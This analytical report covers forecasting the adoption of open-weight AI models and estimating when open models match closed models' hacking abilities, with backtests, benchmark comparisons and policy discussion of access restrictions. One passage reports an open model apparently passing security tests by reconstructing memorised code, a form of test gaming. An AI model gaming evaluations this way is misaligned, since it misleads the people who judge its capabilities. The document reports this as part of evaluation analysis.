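Few adoption forecasts can be scored this way. Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014), in *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, found that researchers rarely publish ranges. According to *Prediction intervals for growth curve forecasts* (1995), ranges are hard to calculate for growth curves because the equations aren't linear and because a forecast of a whole path needs a region around the curve instead of a single interval.

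### Forecasts for electronics, solar panels and computer chips

*Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (Meade and Islam, 2006) reviewed 25 years of research on adoption models, particularly their forecasting accuracy. Many tests in this field were small. Goodwin and his co-authors mention one from 1985 that used two data points and another from 2001 that used five.

Longer records allow better tests. *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995) compared 17 models on 25 records of telephone ownership from 15 countries, scoring each model on the last 10 or 11 years. *Technological Forecasting* used simulated data to compare 29 models, grouped into classes that differed in when growth is fastest. It found that a suitable class was easier to identify than the best single model, so it turned to combining forecasts from several models.

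The 2013 electronics study tested forecasts made before launch. It estimated p and q from the sales of 23 products launched before 1995, using only data up to that year, then forecast 210 annual sales figures for 21 later products.

| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The product's own full sales record | 13.7% |
| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% |
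| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
| Average of the five most similar products | 53.4% |
| Regression on product characteristics | 53.8% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% or 103.1%, depending on the source |

The first two rows use hindsight, so they show the best the method could achieve. The other rows also use some hindsight, because the saturation level came from a curve fitted to each product's later sales. A company forecasting before launch would have had to guess that level, and its errors would probably have been larger.

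Averaging across several older products improved the forecasts, but using more than five or six added little. The researchers scored similarity on 13 characteristics, such as price and portability, and found no strong evidence that the most similar products gave better forecasts than the same number picked at random.

Part of the error arose because newer products had higher values of q, which the regression underestimated by 0.26 on average. A forecaster who uses p and q from 2023 open models to predict the adoption of a 2026 release could make the same mistake, and adding more old models to the data probably wouldn't correct it.

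Even several years of a product's own sales may not be enough to forecast its adoption accurately. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to 33 quarters of data on home solar panels and forecast the next five quarters. The curve's forecasts missed by 47% on average, while the best model's missed by 16%. That model represented individual households deciding whether to buy now or wait, so it used information that the Bass curve didn't.

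The study attributes the Bass curve's poor result to the early stage of adoption. The fitted curve (p = 0.0005 and q = 0.046 a quarter) peaks about 24 years after the start, and only about 4% of eventual adopters had bought panels when the data ended. According to the 2014 review, Bass advised against using his model until adoptions reach 1 to 3% of their peak. Quarterly adoptions on the fitted curve had already reached about 18% of their peak, so passing Bass's minimum doesn't make a forecast reliable.

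Zhou and colleagues tested five methods on weekly sales of 86 Intel processors, and the Bass model did worst. For forecasts 1 to 8 weeks ahead, its average error was 1.8 times that of a method that combines smoothed sales curves from similar products. For forecasts 9 to 16 weeks ahead, the ratio was 1.5. Their own method, a neural network that generates many possible sales paths, did best over both periods.

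### When a Bass curve should beat a straight line

None of these three tests of the Bass model compared it with a straight line, so they can't show which forecasts better. But the shape of the curve suggests when each should be more accurate.

The product in the earlier example has a million eventual adopters, and new adoptions peak after 6.2 years (p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year). Extending a straight line through the totals for years 2 and 3 gives 347,000 adopters in year 6, which is 21% too low because adoption is still speeding up. Extending one through the totals for years 6 and 8 gives 1.08 million in year 12, which is 18% too high and more than the whole market.

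The right Bass curve would avoid both errors, but before the peak, forecasters don't know which curve is right, because very different markets can produce almost the same early figures. The Bass model should therefore do best after the peak, over a long horizon, with data that count each adopter once. A straight line is hard to beat over short periods, or when the data include repeated use by the same people.

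Adoption does not always follow a Bass curve or a straight line. The 2014 review describes products whose adoption fell after rapid growth and took several years to recover. A Bass curve fitted during such a fall would show the market ending, and a straight line would also fail to predict the recovery.

### The citation curve and DeepSeek-R1

The model that Bhandari and colleagues adapted from scientific citations has barely been tested as a forecast. They fitted it to the number of fine-tuned versions of each base model, using all the months available, and judged it by how closely the curve followed those same months. Because they held back no later counts, their result for fine-tunes doesn't measure forecasting accuracy.

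The equation had trouble even describing the adoption of new models, for which a forecast would have been most useful. It failed to fit 10 of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes. All ten, including versions of Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, had come out in July 2024 or later, at most seven months before the paper.

Some of the successful fits imply impossible totals. The published relative fitness of one version of Llama 2 (λ = 15.3) gives an eventual total of about 4.5 million fine-tunes, more than the number of public model repositories on Hugging Face in summer 2026. For a small Qwen1.5 model, the total is 1.7 billion.

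Bhandari and colleagues published one forecast of unseen data. Using 20 days of download data, they predicted that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of its release, or by early April 2025. Lambert and Brand report that R1 had 24.8 million total downloads as of 23 May 2026, more than a year later. The forecast was therefore at least 52 times too high.

The two sources may have counted downloads slightly differently, since Lambert and Brand's early history leaves out abnormal days. But their filter would have had to remove 98% of R1's downloads to explain the difference. All the models they track had only 339 million downloads combined in March 2025.

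### Five-day forecasts of likes

Zhou and colleagues also tested forecasts for open models, although they forecast likes instead of downloads. From a public daily record of Hugging Face's trending models, they chose 12 language models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama. These models had 44 separate spells on the trending list between July 2023 and June 2025. For the 24 spells that lasted at least ten days, they used each method to forecast the second five days from the first five.

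| Method | Average error (log scale) | Error in peak daily likes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' neural network | 0.38 | 55 |
| Combined curves from similar models | 0.45 | 70 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.49 | 78 |
| Bayesian customer model | 0.52 | 85 |
| Bass | 0.58 | 95 |

An error of 0.58 on this scale means that forecasts of new likes per day were off by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the neural network. The Bass model also came last when Zhou and colleagues used the pinball loss to score the whole range of forecasts.

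The gain came partly from comparing models. When Zhou and colleagues removed the curves of similar models from their network, its error rose by 13%. Some of those models may have come out after the one being forecast, which would have given the network information that nobody had at the time.

This test is weak evidence about adoption over months. A spell on the trending list can begin long after release, and the test includes only spells of at least ten days, which excludes models that people forgot within a week. The comparison also leaves out a straight-line forecast, so even the best method tested might not beat the simplest one.

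Predicting which models are popular is easier than forecasting their growth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used 31 features to separate popular models from others among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Given one popular model and one other, its classifier would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. Documentation length was among the most useful features. But all the data came from a single day, and developers may write longer documentation for a model after it becomes popular. The classifier might do much worse using only what was on each model's page at release.

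### DeepSeek OCR after 90 days

Lambert and Brand's figures allow a small backtest of downloads. DeepSeek OCR, the image-reading model, had these totals:

| Days after release | Downloads | Rough Bass fit |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.302 million | 0.8 million |
| 14 | 1.3 million | 1.7 million |
| 30 | 4.3 million | 4.4 million |
| 60 | 9.4 million | 9.7 million |
| 90 | 12.8 million | 12.7 million |
| 180 | 21.4 million | 14.0 million |

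The Bass curve is fitted to only the first 90 days of downloads, with m = 14 million, p = 0.007 and q = 0.039 a day. The fit looks excellent from day 30 to day 90, but its forecast for day 180 is 35% too low. Assuming that downloads would stop on day 90 would have given a forecast 40% too low, which is only slightly worse.

Between days 60 and 90 the model gained 3.4 million downloads, or about 113,000 a day. Another 90 days at that pace gives

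12.8 + 90 × 3.4/30 = 23.0 million

which is about 7% too high. These percentages are for total downloads, most of which had already happened by day 90. Looking only at the following 90 days, the model gained 8.6 million downloads. The straight line predicted 10.2 million and the Bass curve 1.2 million.

The Bass curve overestimated how much downloads would slow. They fell from 170,000 a day in the second month to 113,000 in the third, which under the Bass curve meant that the market was running out of new adopters. But downloads still averaged about 96,000 a day over the next three months.

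Repeated downloads can explain this. Someone can adopt a model for the first time only once, but a program can request the same files every day for years. A better equation for downloads would be

downloads per day = new adopters + r × adopters so far

where r is the average number of repeat requests per adopter per day. When the last new adopter arrives, the first term falls to zero but the second stays constant, so total downloads keep rising in a straight line. A thousand programs that each checked the model every 15 minutes would be enough to produce 96,000 downloads a day. The public counts can't show how many of the requests were actually repeats.

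The straight line does much worse from an earlier start date.

| Forecast made on | Straight line for day 180 | Bass curve for day 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 60 | 29.8 million (39% too high) | About 10 million (roughly half the true figure) |
| Day 90 | 23.0 million (7% too high) | 14.0 million (35% too low) |

One more month of data raised the Bass curve's ceiling from about 10 million to 14 million, the same drift that Van den Bulte and Lilien found in other products. The day-60 fit also uses only four totals, and Goodwin and his co-authors excluded any older product with fewer than five sales figures.

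Lambert and Brand give totals at day 180 for two other models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2 Thinking. The ranges below cover Bass curves that fit the first 90 days about equally well.

| Model | Downloads by day 180 | Straight line from days 60–90 | Rough Bass fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek OCR | 21.4 million | 23.0 million | 14.0 million |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.5 million | 21.7 million | 13–16 million |
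| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.4 million | 2.2 million | 1.5–2.1 million |

The line's forecast was almost exactly right for GPT-OSS 120B but 57% too high for Kimi K2 Thinking, whose downloads slowed sharply after the third month. The Bass curves did better for Kimi K2 Thinking, though how much better depends on which curve the forecaster chose.

The records of three AI models, including DeepSeek OCR, show that a good fit over 90 days is poor evidence of a good forecast for the next 90, and that the best method can differ from one AI model to another. Three models are too few to prove a general rule.

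### A test on thousands of models

Public data would allow a much larger test. Longpre and colleagues released the weekly download histories behind their study, which run to August 2025. The test could use every language model that had at least 10,000 downloads in its first four weeks. A forecaster would have known a model's early downloads at the time, whereas a list of today's most popular models would leave out those that started well and then faded.

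Researchers could tune each method on models released before 2024, then test it on models released from January 2024 to February 2025. This leaves 26 weeks of data for even the latest releases. For each model, they would make forecasts after 4, 8 and 13 weeks and check them at week 26. Any borrowed parameters would have to come from data that existed on the forecast date.

The test would compare three simple methods with the Bass model, a Bass model with repeat downloads, the citation curve and an average of all the forecasts. The first simple method would assume no further downloads, and the second would extend a straight line through the last four weeks. The third would let the recent pace fade gradually, which might have helped with Kimi K2 Thinking.

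The main score should be each method's error in predicting new downloads after the forecast date, divided by the error of a straight-line forecast. Researchers should also check whether 80% ranges contain about 80% of the outcomes, and how well each method predicts the date when an AI model passes a threshold such as a million downloads. The test must include models that never pass the threshold, so that it also counts wrong predictions that they would.

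Even with thousands of models, the tests would not all be independent. Downloads of dozens of Qwen models, for example, may rise together because of one popular release or one piece of software that downloads them all. Researchers could account for this by resampling whole families of models instead of individual ones when they calculate the uncertainty.

A second round could use the daily totals that Lambert and Brand have collected since July 2025. By December 2026, every model released before early June had at least 180 days of history. Researchers should run this round separately, because the public totals include the same-day repeats that Longpre and colleagues removed from their data. If the Bass curve fails because of repeated requests, it should do better on the Longpre data than on the public totals.

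## Forecasting when a closed model will be matched and widely run

An adoption curve for an open model starts on the day its weights come out. If only closed models have a capability, a forecaster first has to estimate when an open model with that capability will be released.

### Three ways to date a match

The simplest method extends the trend in the lag between closed and open models. Suppose open models are six months behind today and the lag is shrinking by half a month every month. They will match a closed model released today after four months, because by then the lag will have fallen to four months. If the trend continues, the lag reaches zero after a year and then turns negative. The method doesn't stop the lag from falling below zero, so it is only usable over short periods.

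Another method extrapolates from open models' own scores. If the best open model is D points behind a closed model and open scores rise by r points a month, open models will catch up in D/r months. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can produce working demonstrations of 1,507 real flaws in open-source software. Citizen Hacker, a website that tracks how quickly other models are approaching Claude Mythos Preview, lists Mythos at 83.1% and the open model GLM-5.1 at 68.7%. GLM-5.1 came out in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% in June. A straight line through those two scores reaches 83.1% on 3 August. A logistic curve, which slows as it approaches 100%, reaches it on 15 August. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, and Z.ai published its weights on 28 August, so both forecasts were less than a month early.

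The same method did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in June and Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in July. Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, scored 78.0%, and a line through the June and July scores would reach that level in late March 2027. Then GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, and a line from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 moved the forecast five months earlier, to late October 2026.

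The third method uses past gaps to estimate the chance of a match in each month after a closed model's release. It can include censored gaps, which are those still open when the data end. In a hypothetical set of eight closed models, open models matched four, after 3, 4, 5 and 7 months. The other four have gone unmatched for 2, 5, 6 and 9 months so far.

| Months after release | Closed models followed that long without a match | Matched that month | Chance of a match | Share still unmatched |
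|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 86% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 57% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 29% |

The last column is the running product of the monthly chances of staying unmatched, so the 57% in month 5 is 6/7 × 5/6 × 4/5. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. By this estimate, open models match 43% of closed models within five months and more than half only by month 7. A forecaster who dropped the four unmatched models would find that half of the remaining models were matched by month 4 and three-quarters by month 5, and would tell defenders to expect a match two or three months too early.

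Forecasters can also use the monthly chances to revise a forecast as time passes. In this example, a closed model that is still unmatched after five months has a 50% chance of a match by month 7, but that figure is based on only two models. Real gaps also aren't independent, since one strong open release can close several at once. A dozen past gaps may therefore provide only four or five separate pieces of evidence.

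All three methods assume that the next closed model will resemble earlier ones. Mythos Preview didn't. Epoch AI puts it about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open models follow the closed trend with a delay of L months, they should reach a model that is s months ahead of the trend after

wait = L + s

Adding AISI's cyber lag of 4 to 7 months gives 11 to 14 months, or March to June 2027. If we ignored the jump, the forecast would be August to November 2026.

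### A zero lag on 3 December 2026

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extrapolates the lag between closed and open models on one index of general ability. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and if it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would reach zero on the date in the title.

Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date seriously. He repeated the calculation on 18 measures from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. Most of the apparent catching up came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other measures, the lag had grown moderately.

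On 3 December, Raschka put the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind. The straight line's forecast was therefore 93 days too low, and the flat average of roughly 150 days was a little under 60 days too high. This comparison is loose because Raschka used a different index from the same company and the average covers 18 separate measures.

The result also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days, which is closer to zero than to five months. The flat forecast was closer in December partly because no better open model had appeared since.

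Raschka's release-day lags for leading open models have risen and fallen since 2024, so they have no steady trend to extrapolate. A line through the lags for Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro reaches zero in late May 2027, but that date is no more reliable than Dborin's.

The lag reaches zero only when an open model matches every public closed model. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) puts the chance of an open model briefly taking sole first place on a broad index during 2027 at 35 to 45%, and the chance of one leading on at least 91 days, a quarter of the year, at 13%. These figures imply that an open model that reached first place would have about a one-in-three chance of leading for that many days. That seems fair, since FutureSearch says the typical leader loses its place after about seven weeks. FutureSearch made the forecast in mid-2026, when the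 best open model was GLM-5.2 and no open model had ever held sole first place on such an index. K3.1 Pro's smaller lag is a reason to raise the 35 to 45% estimate somewhat.

### Forecasts of an open Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people began forecasting almost at once when everyone would have something similar.

Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities* reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote in April 2026 that Chinese models, possibly open-weight ones, could reach Mythos's level within nine months, or by January 2027. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported in July that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. The 12 months end in April 2027 if counted from the April announcement, or in July 2027 if counted from the report. Anthropic's forecast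 covers closed models as well as open ones, so OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, counts towards it.

The most detailed forecast was Citizen Hacker's *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* In late April it gave an 85% probability of "full parity before the end of 2026". Parity meant reaching Mythos Preview's scores on three tests: 94.5% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) and 83.1% on CyberGym.

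For each test, the project fitted a logistic curve to the record-setting scores, or a straight line where the curve didn't work. It then resampled the data 1,000 times, refitted the curve each time and counted how often the result crossed the threshold by 31 December. It multiplied the three probabilities to get the 85%.

Citizen Hacker's *The Metric* acknowledges that each curve in this calculation rests on only five or six scores. Resampling so few points shows how much the curve depends on each one, but it can't show whether progress will continue at the same rate. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the three tests are independent. Better training tends to raise all three scores together, so the product is probably too low. If the probability for each test were 90%, the product would be 73%, but the true figure could be as high as 90%.

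A larger problem has the opposite effect. The site says it tracks downloadable models, but it fitted the curves to all "non-restricted" models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The 85% is therefore the probability that some generally available model, open or closed, would match Mythos Preview by the deadline. Open models on their own would take longer. In April the best of them was 6.1 points short on GPQA Diamond, and the site estimated that the gap was closing by about 2 points a quarter. At that rate, open models would need just over nine months to catch up on that test alone, and would miss the deadline.

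The project had also measured how long open models took to match closed ones on an older coding benchmark, and found that the time had fallen from 440 days to 106. Adding 106 days to the date Mythos Preview was announced would have given a forecast of 22 July 2026 for an open match, but the benchmark's results were contaminated.

In the summer, people disagreed just as much about how close open models already were. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published on 26 June, that open models had already closed the gap. A few weeks later Drew Dennison, who runs technology at the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that "nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at generating exploits, even though Semgrep had just found GLM-5.2 slightly better than Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw. Dennison was right in July, but that changed before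 the end of August.

Forecasting platforms mostly asked easier questions. In March, Manifold's play-money market *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* put the probability of a better open model by the end of 2026 at 75%. To count as better, a model had to win in only one major benchmark category. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April.

The Manifold market *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available* would count any model available to the American public that matched Mythos Preview on three of five coding benchmarks. In May, its traders' median date was September, and they gave June a 20% chance. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. If Fable 5's scores qualify, its release came three months before the median date, but Fable 5 is a closed model, so the release had no bearing on uncontrolled use.

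Metaculus, a forecasting site with more detailed rules, has also had trouble with definitions. Its question *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* resolved yes before its 2027 deadline. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked a similar question about successive years in *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*. It resolved no for 2024 and yes for 2025, but Metaculus annulled the question for 2026.

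### What counts as Mythos-level

Whether an open model has matched Mythos Preview depends on which of its abilities the forecaster had in mind.

| Definition | First open model known to meet it | Wait from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completes AISI's range "The Last Ones" at least once in ten runs | Kimi K3, 27 July | 111 days |
| Scores 83.1% on CyberGym | GLM-5.3, 28 August | 143 days |
| Builds complete attacks unaided | GLM-5.3, 28 August | 143 days |
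| Beats Fable 5 on Raschka's index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November | 211 days |
| Scores 165 on Epoch AI's cyber index | None by 16 October | At least 192 days |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the 32-step range "The Last Ones". It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps (AISI, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The completion counts alone aren't enough to show that Mythos Preview is better. If the two models were equally good and made four completions between them, Mythos Preview would get at least three about 29% of the time.

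Other results from the K3 assessment show that K3 was almost certainly weaker than the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. A definition of "matched" that K3 met in July was therefore too lenient for anyone worried about complete attacks on well-tested software.

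GLM-5.3 passed narrowly on CyberGym, beating Mythos Preview by 1.4 points in a single run, about the difference that chance would produce between two equally good models. By the figures in Z.ai's model card, a DeepSeek V4-Pro version labelled 0813 also passed, with 83.3%, so the true wait may be some days shorter. The date of GLM-5.3's weights is also uncertain, since the Italian IT company Noze (2026) puts it at 25 August, three days earlier than Cornelißen does.

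Memorised code could also have helped. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. CyberGym also draws on open-source projects, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with them. This is a reason to doubt CyberGym as a measure of ability, but it is not clear evidence that the benchmark favoured GLM-5.3, because Irregular has seen closed models reconstruct code from memory too.

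The gap is wider on tests of longer attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the company's best result for an open model. Irregular saw the same progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 tasks under the longer time limit and Fable 5 completed 247. That comparison is rough because, as Noze points out, Z.ai didn't list Fable 5 among the models it tested itself.

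Anthropic researchers Fasano and colleagues nevertheless wrote in September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They meant that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without help, which is true. Abdullahi (2026) more cautiously used "nears" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*. If a forecast question required only "parity", its judges would have to argue over whether GLM-5.3 qualified.

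Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored Fable 5 on Raschka's index of general ability, but Moonshot had deliberately removed hacking data from its training. Someone who defined "Mythos-level" by general ability would date the match to November at the latest, even though Moonshot had weakened the model at hacking, the skill that made Mythos Preview worrying.

A forecast also needs to define which tools the model can use. In Semgrep's test of flaw detection, GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a bare prompt, and the best Claude model scored 37% in Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-5.5 scored 61% inside software that Semgrep had built to point models at likely targets. If a forecast allows such software, an open model could reach a threshold months earlier than it would with a bare prompt.

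With these definitions, the forecasts stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Open equivalent of GPT-4 (Metaculus) | End of 2026 | Resolved yes |
| Open model better than Opus 4.5, 75% (Manifold) | End of 2026 | Condition met in April |
| Public coding model at Mythos level (Manifold) | None | Probably met in June, by a closed model |
| Match on three tests, 85% (Citizen Hacker) | End of 2026 | Open models have passed CyberGym; the other two tests are unsettled |
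| Chinese model at Mythos level (Mollick) | January 2027 | Met for building complete attacks, not for equal cyber scores |
| Many companies with Mythos-class models (Anthropic) | April to July 2027 | Partly met |

Citizen Hacker's forecast may be hard to settle even after its deadline. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists 16 benchmarks, but not GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Pro. Developers stop reporting a test once newer ones replace it, so forecasters who tie a forecast to named benchmarks should also specify who will run them.

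Mollick's nine-month forecast looks like the best of these. Z.ai published a model that could build complete attacks less than five months after Mythos Preview's announcement, well within his window. The forecast of 11 to 14 months, which allowed for Mythos Preview's jump, was much too late for that ability. It could still prove right for matching Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's cyber index, where GLM-5.3 was five points short.

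### Dates for a closed model released in January 2027

Suppose a closed developer releases a model with a new hacking ability on 1 January 2027. A forecast of how quickly that ability will spread needs three inputs. The ranges below are judgements based on the evidence so far, each meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value.

| Input | 80% range | Middle | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
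| Closed release to open match | 3–10 months | 5.5 months | 64 days for K3.1 Pro, 4–7 months for hacking, over 8 months to match GPT-5 |
| Open weights to broad hosting | 0–3 weeks | 1 week | Seven hosts for K3 on its first day; GLM-5.3's trillions of tokens within nine days |
| Open match to a model that fits on a gaming card | 6–20 months | 11 months | Epoch AI's 2025 estimate and Osman's 18 months |

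Here an open match means that a model's weights are public and an independent test shows it has the ability. Broad hosting means a trillion routed tokens in a week. The last input ends when an open model with the same ability, perhaps a much smaller successor, runs on one gaming graphics card.

The total delay is unlikely to be as short as 9 months or as long as 30, the sums of the shortest and longest estimates for the match and the hardware wait, because both delays would rarely be that short or that long together. The dates below are based on treating the delays as independent and giving each a lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero and allows for occasional long waits.

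| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open model matches the closed one | 1 April 2027 | Mid-June 2027 | 1 November 2027 |
| Hosts serve it widely | Mid-April 2027 | Late June 2027 | Mid-November 2027 |
| A model with the ability runs on a gaming card | Late November 2027 | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The first row applies to a well-funded group with its own servers. Home users would have to wait about a year longer. A threshold such as 10,000 private machines would be reached later still, but the existing data are too poor to estimate how much later.

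The wait for consumer hardware accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty in the final date, measured by variance. The variances of independent delays add up, and the hardware wait has a variance of about 37 months squared, compared with about 9 for the capability lag. Hosting contributes less than 1% of the total. For the two earlier events, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the capability lag.

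Assuming that capability lags and hardware waits are independent probably makes the range for the last event slightly too wide, because open models that match a closed model sooner may tend to be enormous and so have longer hardware waits.

Better hardware data would therefore improve the forecast for home use more than anything else. A new estimate should test whether small or heavily compressed models can still carry out complete attacks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released alongside GLM-5.3, would be a good one to test. It has 321 billion parameters, and by 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, nearly five times as often as the full model. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it needs about 161 GB of memory, five times what the largest gaming card has. Users had posted versions of GLM-5.3 in several compressed formats within days, so getting the files isn't the obstacle.

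The forecast for the match should change every month, even when there is no news. If no open model has matched the closed one by mid-June 2027, the middle date moves to mid-August and the 90% date to late December. If a private test by AISI or CAISI shows that a new open model is close to the threshold, both dates should move earlier. A public benchmark score from the model's own developer should count for less, given the evidence of memorised code.

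Routing data on requests to independent hosts would settle the hosting date within days.

None of the ranges accounts for the leading open developers deciding to stop publishing such models. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot now aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". China's draft export controls would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding flaws. Past gaps provide little evidence about the effect of either, because most closed before developers began withholding hacking skills.

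A forecaster can allow for this by setting aside some probability that no open model matches the closed one during the forecast period. Setting aside 10% would lower the chance of a match by mid-June 2027 from 50% to 45%, and by 1 November from 90% to 81%. The 10% would be too low if a second large Chinese developer adopted Moonshot's policy, or if the commerce ministry refused a licence for a model like GLM-5.3.

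## What the lag means for strategies that restrict access

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous capability from the day it appears in a closed model until anyone can run a model with the same capability and no safeguards. For the hypothetical model of January 2027, this window has an even chance of ending by mid-June. Governments and companies can try to lengthen the window by restricting access, or try to get more done before it ends.

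### Nonproliferation and the comparison with uranium

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed restricting access to dangerous AI much as governments restrict access to nuclear weapons. They wanted to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and other malicious groups. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* describes the three parts of their plan. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of dangerous models, and technical safeguards would make the models less useful for attacks.

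Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which inspectors can track. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcement has still required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb falling until the traces in ordinary soil would be enough. Inspectors would then have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

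The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI ability falls in this way. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

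Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in 2023 that cheaper training also helps the leading developers. If training becomes ten times cheaper, a small laboratory can afford a model that only the richest could build before. But a company with a hundred times the budget can use the savings to build a more capable model. More developers gain access to each existing capability, while the biggest spenders tend to reach new ones first. Everyone else can see from the leaders' models what is coming, but the lead doesn't keep any particular capability scarce.

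Toner therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. Chip controls may limit how many companies can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of processors, but they can't stop someone from running GLM-5.2 in a basement on eight processors of the right kind.

### Using the delay to adapt

Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". She would use it to train the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, build new defensive tools into common software, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines.

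She still supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping new frontier models private at first, but she rejects trying to indefinitely prevent a capability from spreading. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation actually want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. The dispute is then mostly about how much delay restrictions can achieve and how much they burden everyone else.

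Toner's argument depends on the buffer being long enough. She writes that a task that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. That roughly matches the earlier estimate of one to two years for home users, but a well-funded group with its own servers may have to wait only a few months. She accepts that adaptation could fail if the buffer is very short or several new threats arrive together.

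Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptations by the stage at which they interrupt the harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff. The company can make the attack harder to start by making staff contact details harder to find. It can restrict who can open sensitive files, so that a successful trick is less likely to expose them. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that stolen files are less useful to a buyer. These defences don't depend on which model the criminal uses. Bernardi and colleagues give such examples to prompt ideas, and don't test how well they work.

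A closed developer's lead helps defenders most when the new capability also helps them fix the weaknesses it exposes. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* argues that giving defenders early access works unusually well in cybersecurity, because a model that finds a flaw can help fix it. A model that understands dangerous viruses might likewise help design a vaccine, but testing and manufacturing the vaccine would take much longer than writing a patch. Early access also does little for a hospital or school that can't afford better security, or that depends on old systems that nobody writes patches for.

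### What each restriction could delay

Restrictions act on different parts of the delay, so a change in the overall lag can't show which of them worked.

| Measure | Interval it could lengthen | Data that would show an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Closed model's completion to uncontrolled copies | Confirmed thefts and leaks, and how soon copies spread |
| Limits on distillation | Closed release to open match | Lags of developers that lost access, compared with those that kept it |
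| Chip controls | Closed release to open match | Followers' total compute and their later lags |
| Staged access | Closed model's completion to public release, and perhaps to open match | Whether open matches follow the private launch or the public one |
| Limits on open release | Open model's completion to published weights | Release dates, and how soon another developer publishes an equal model |
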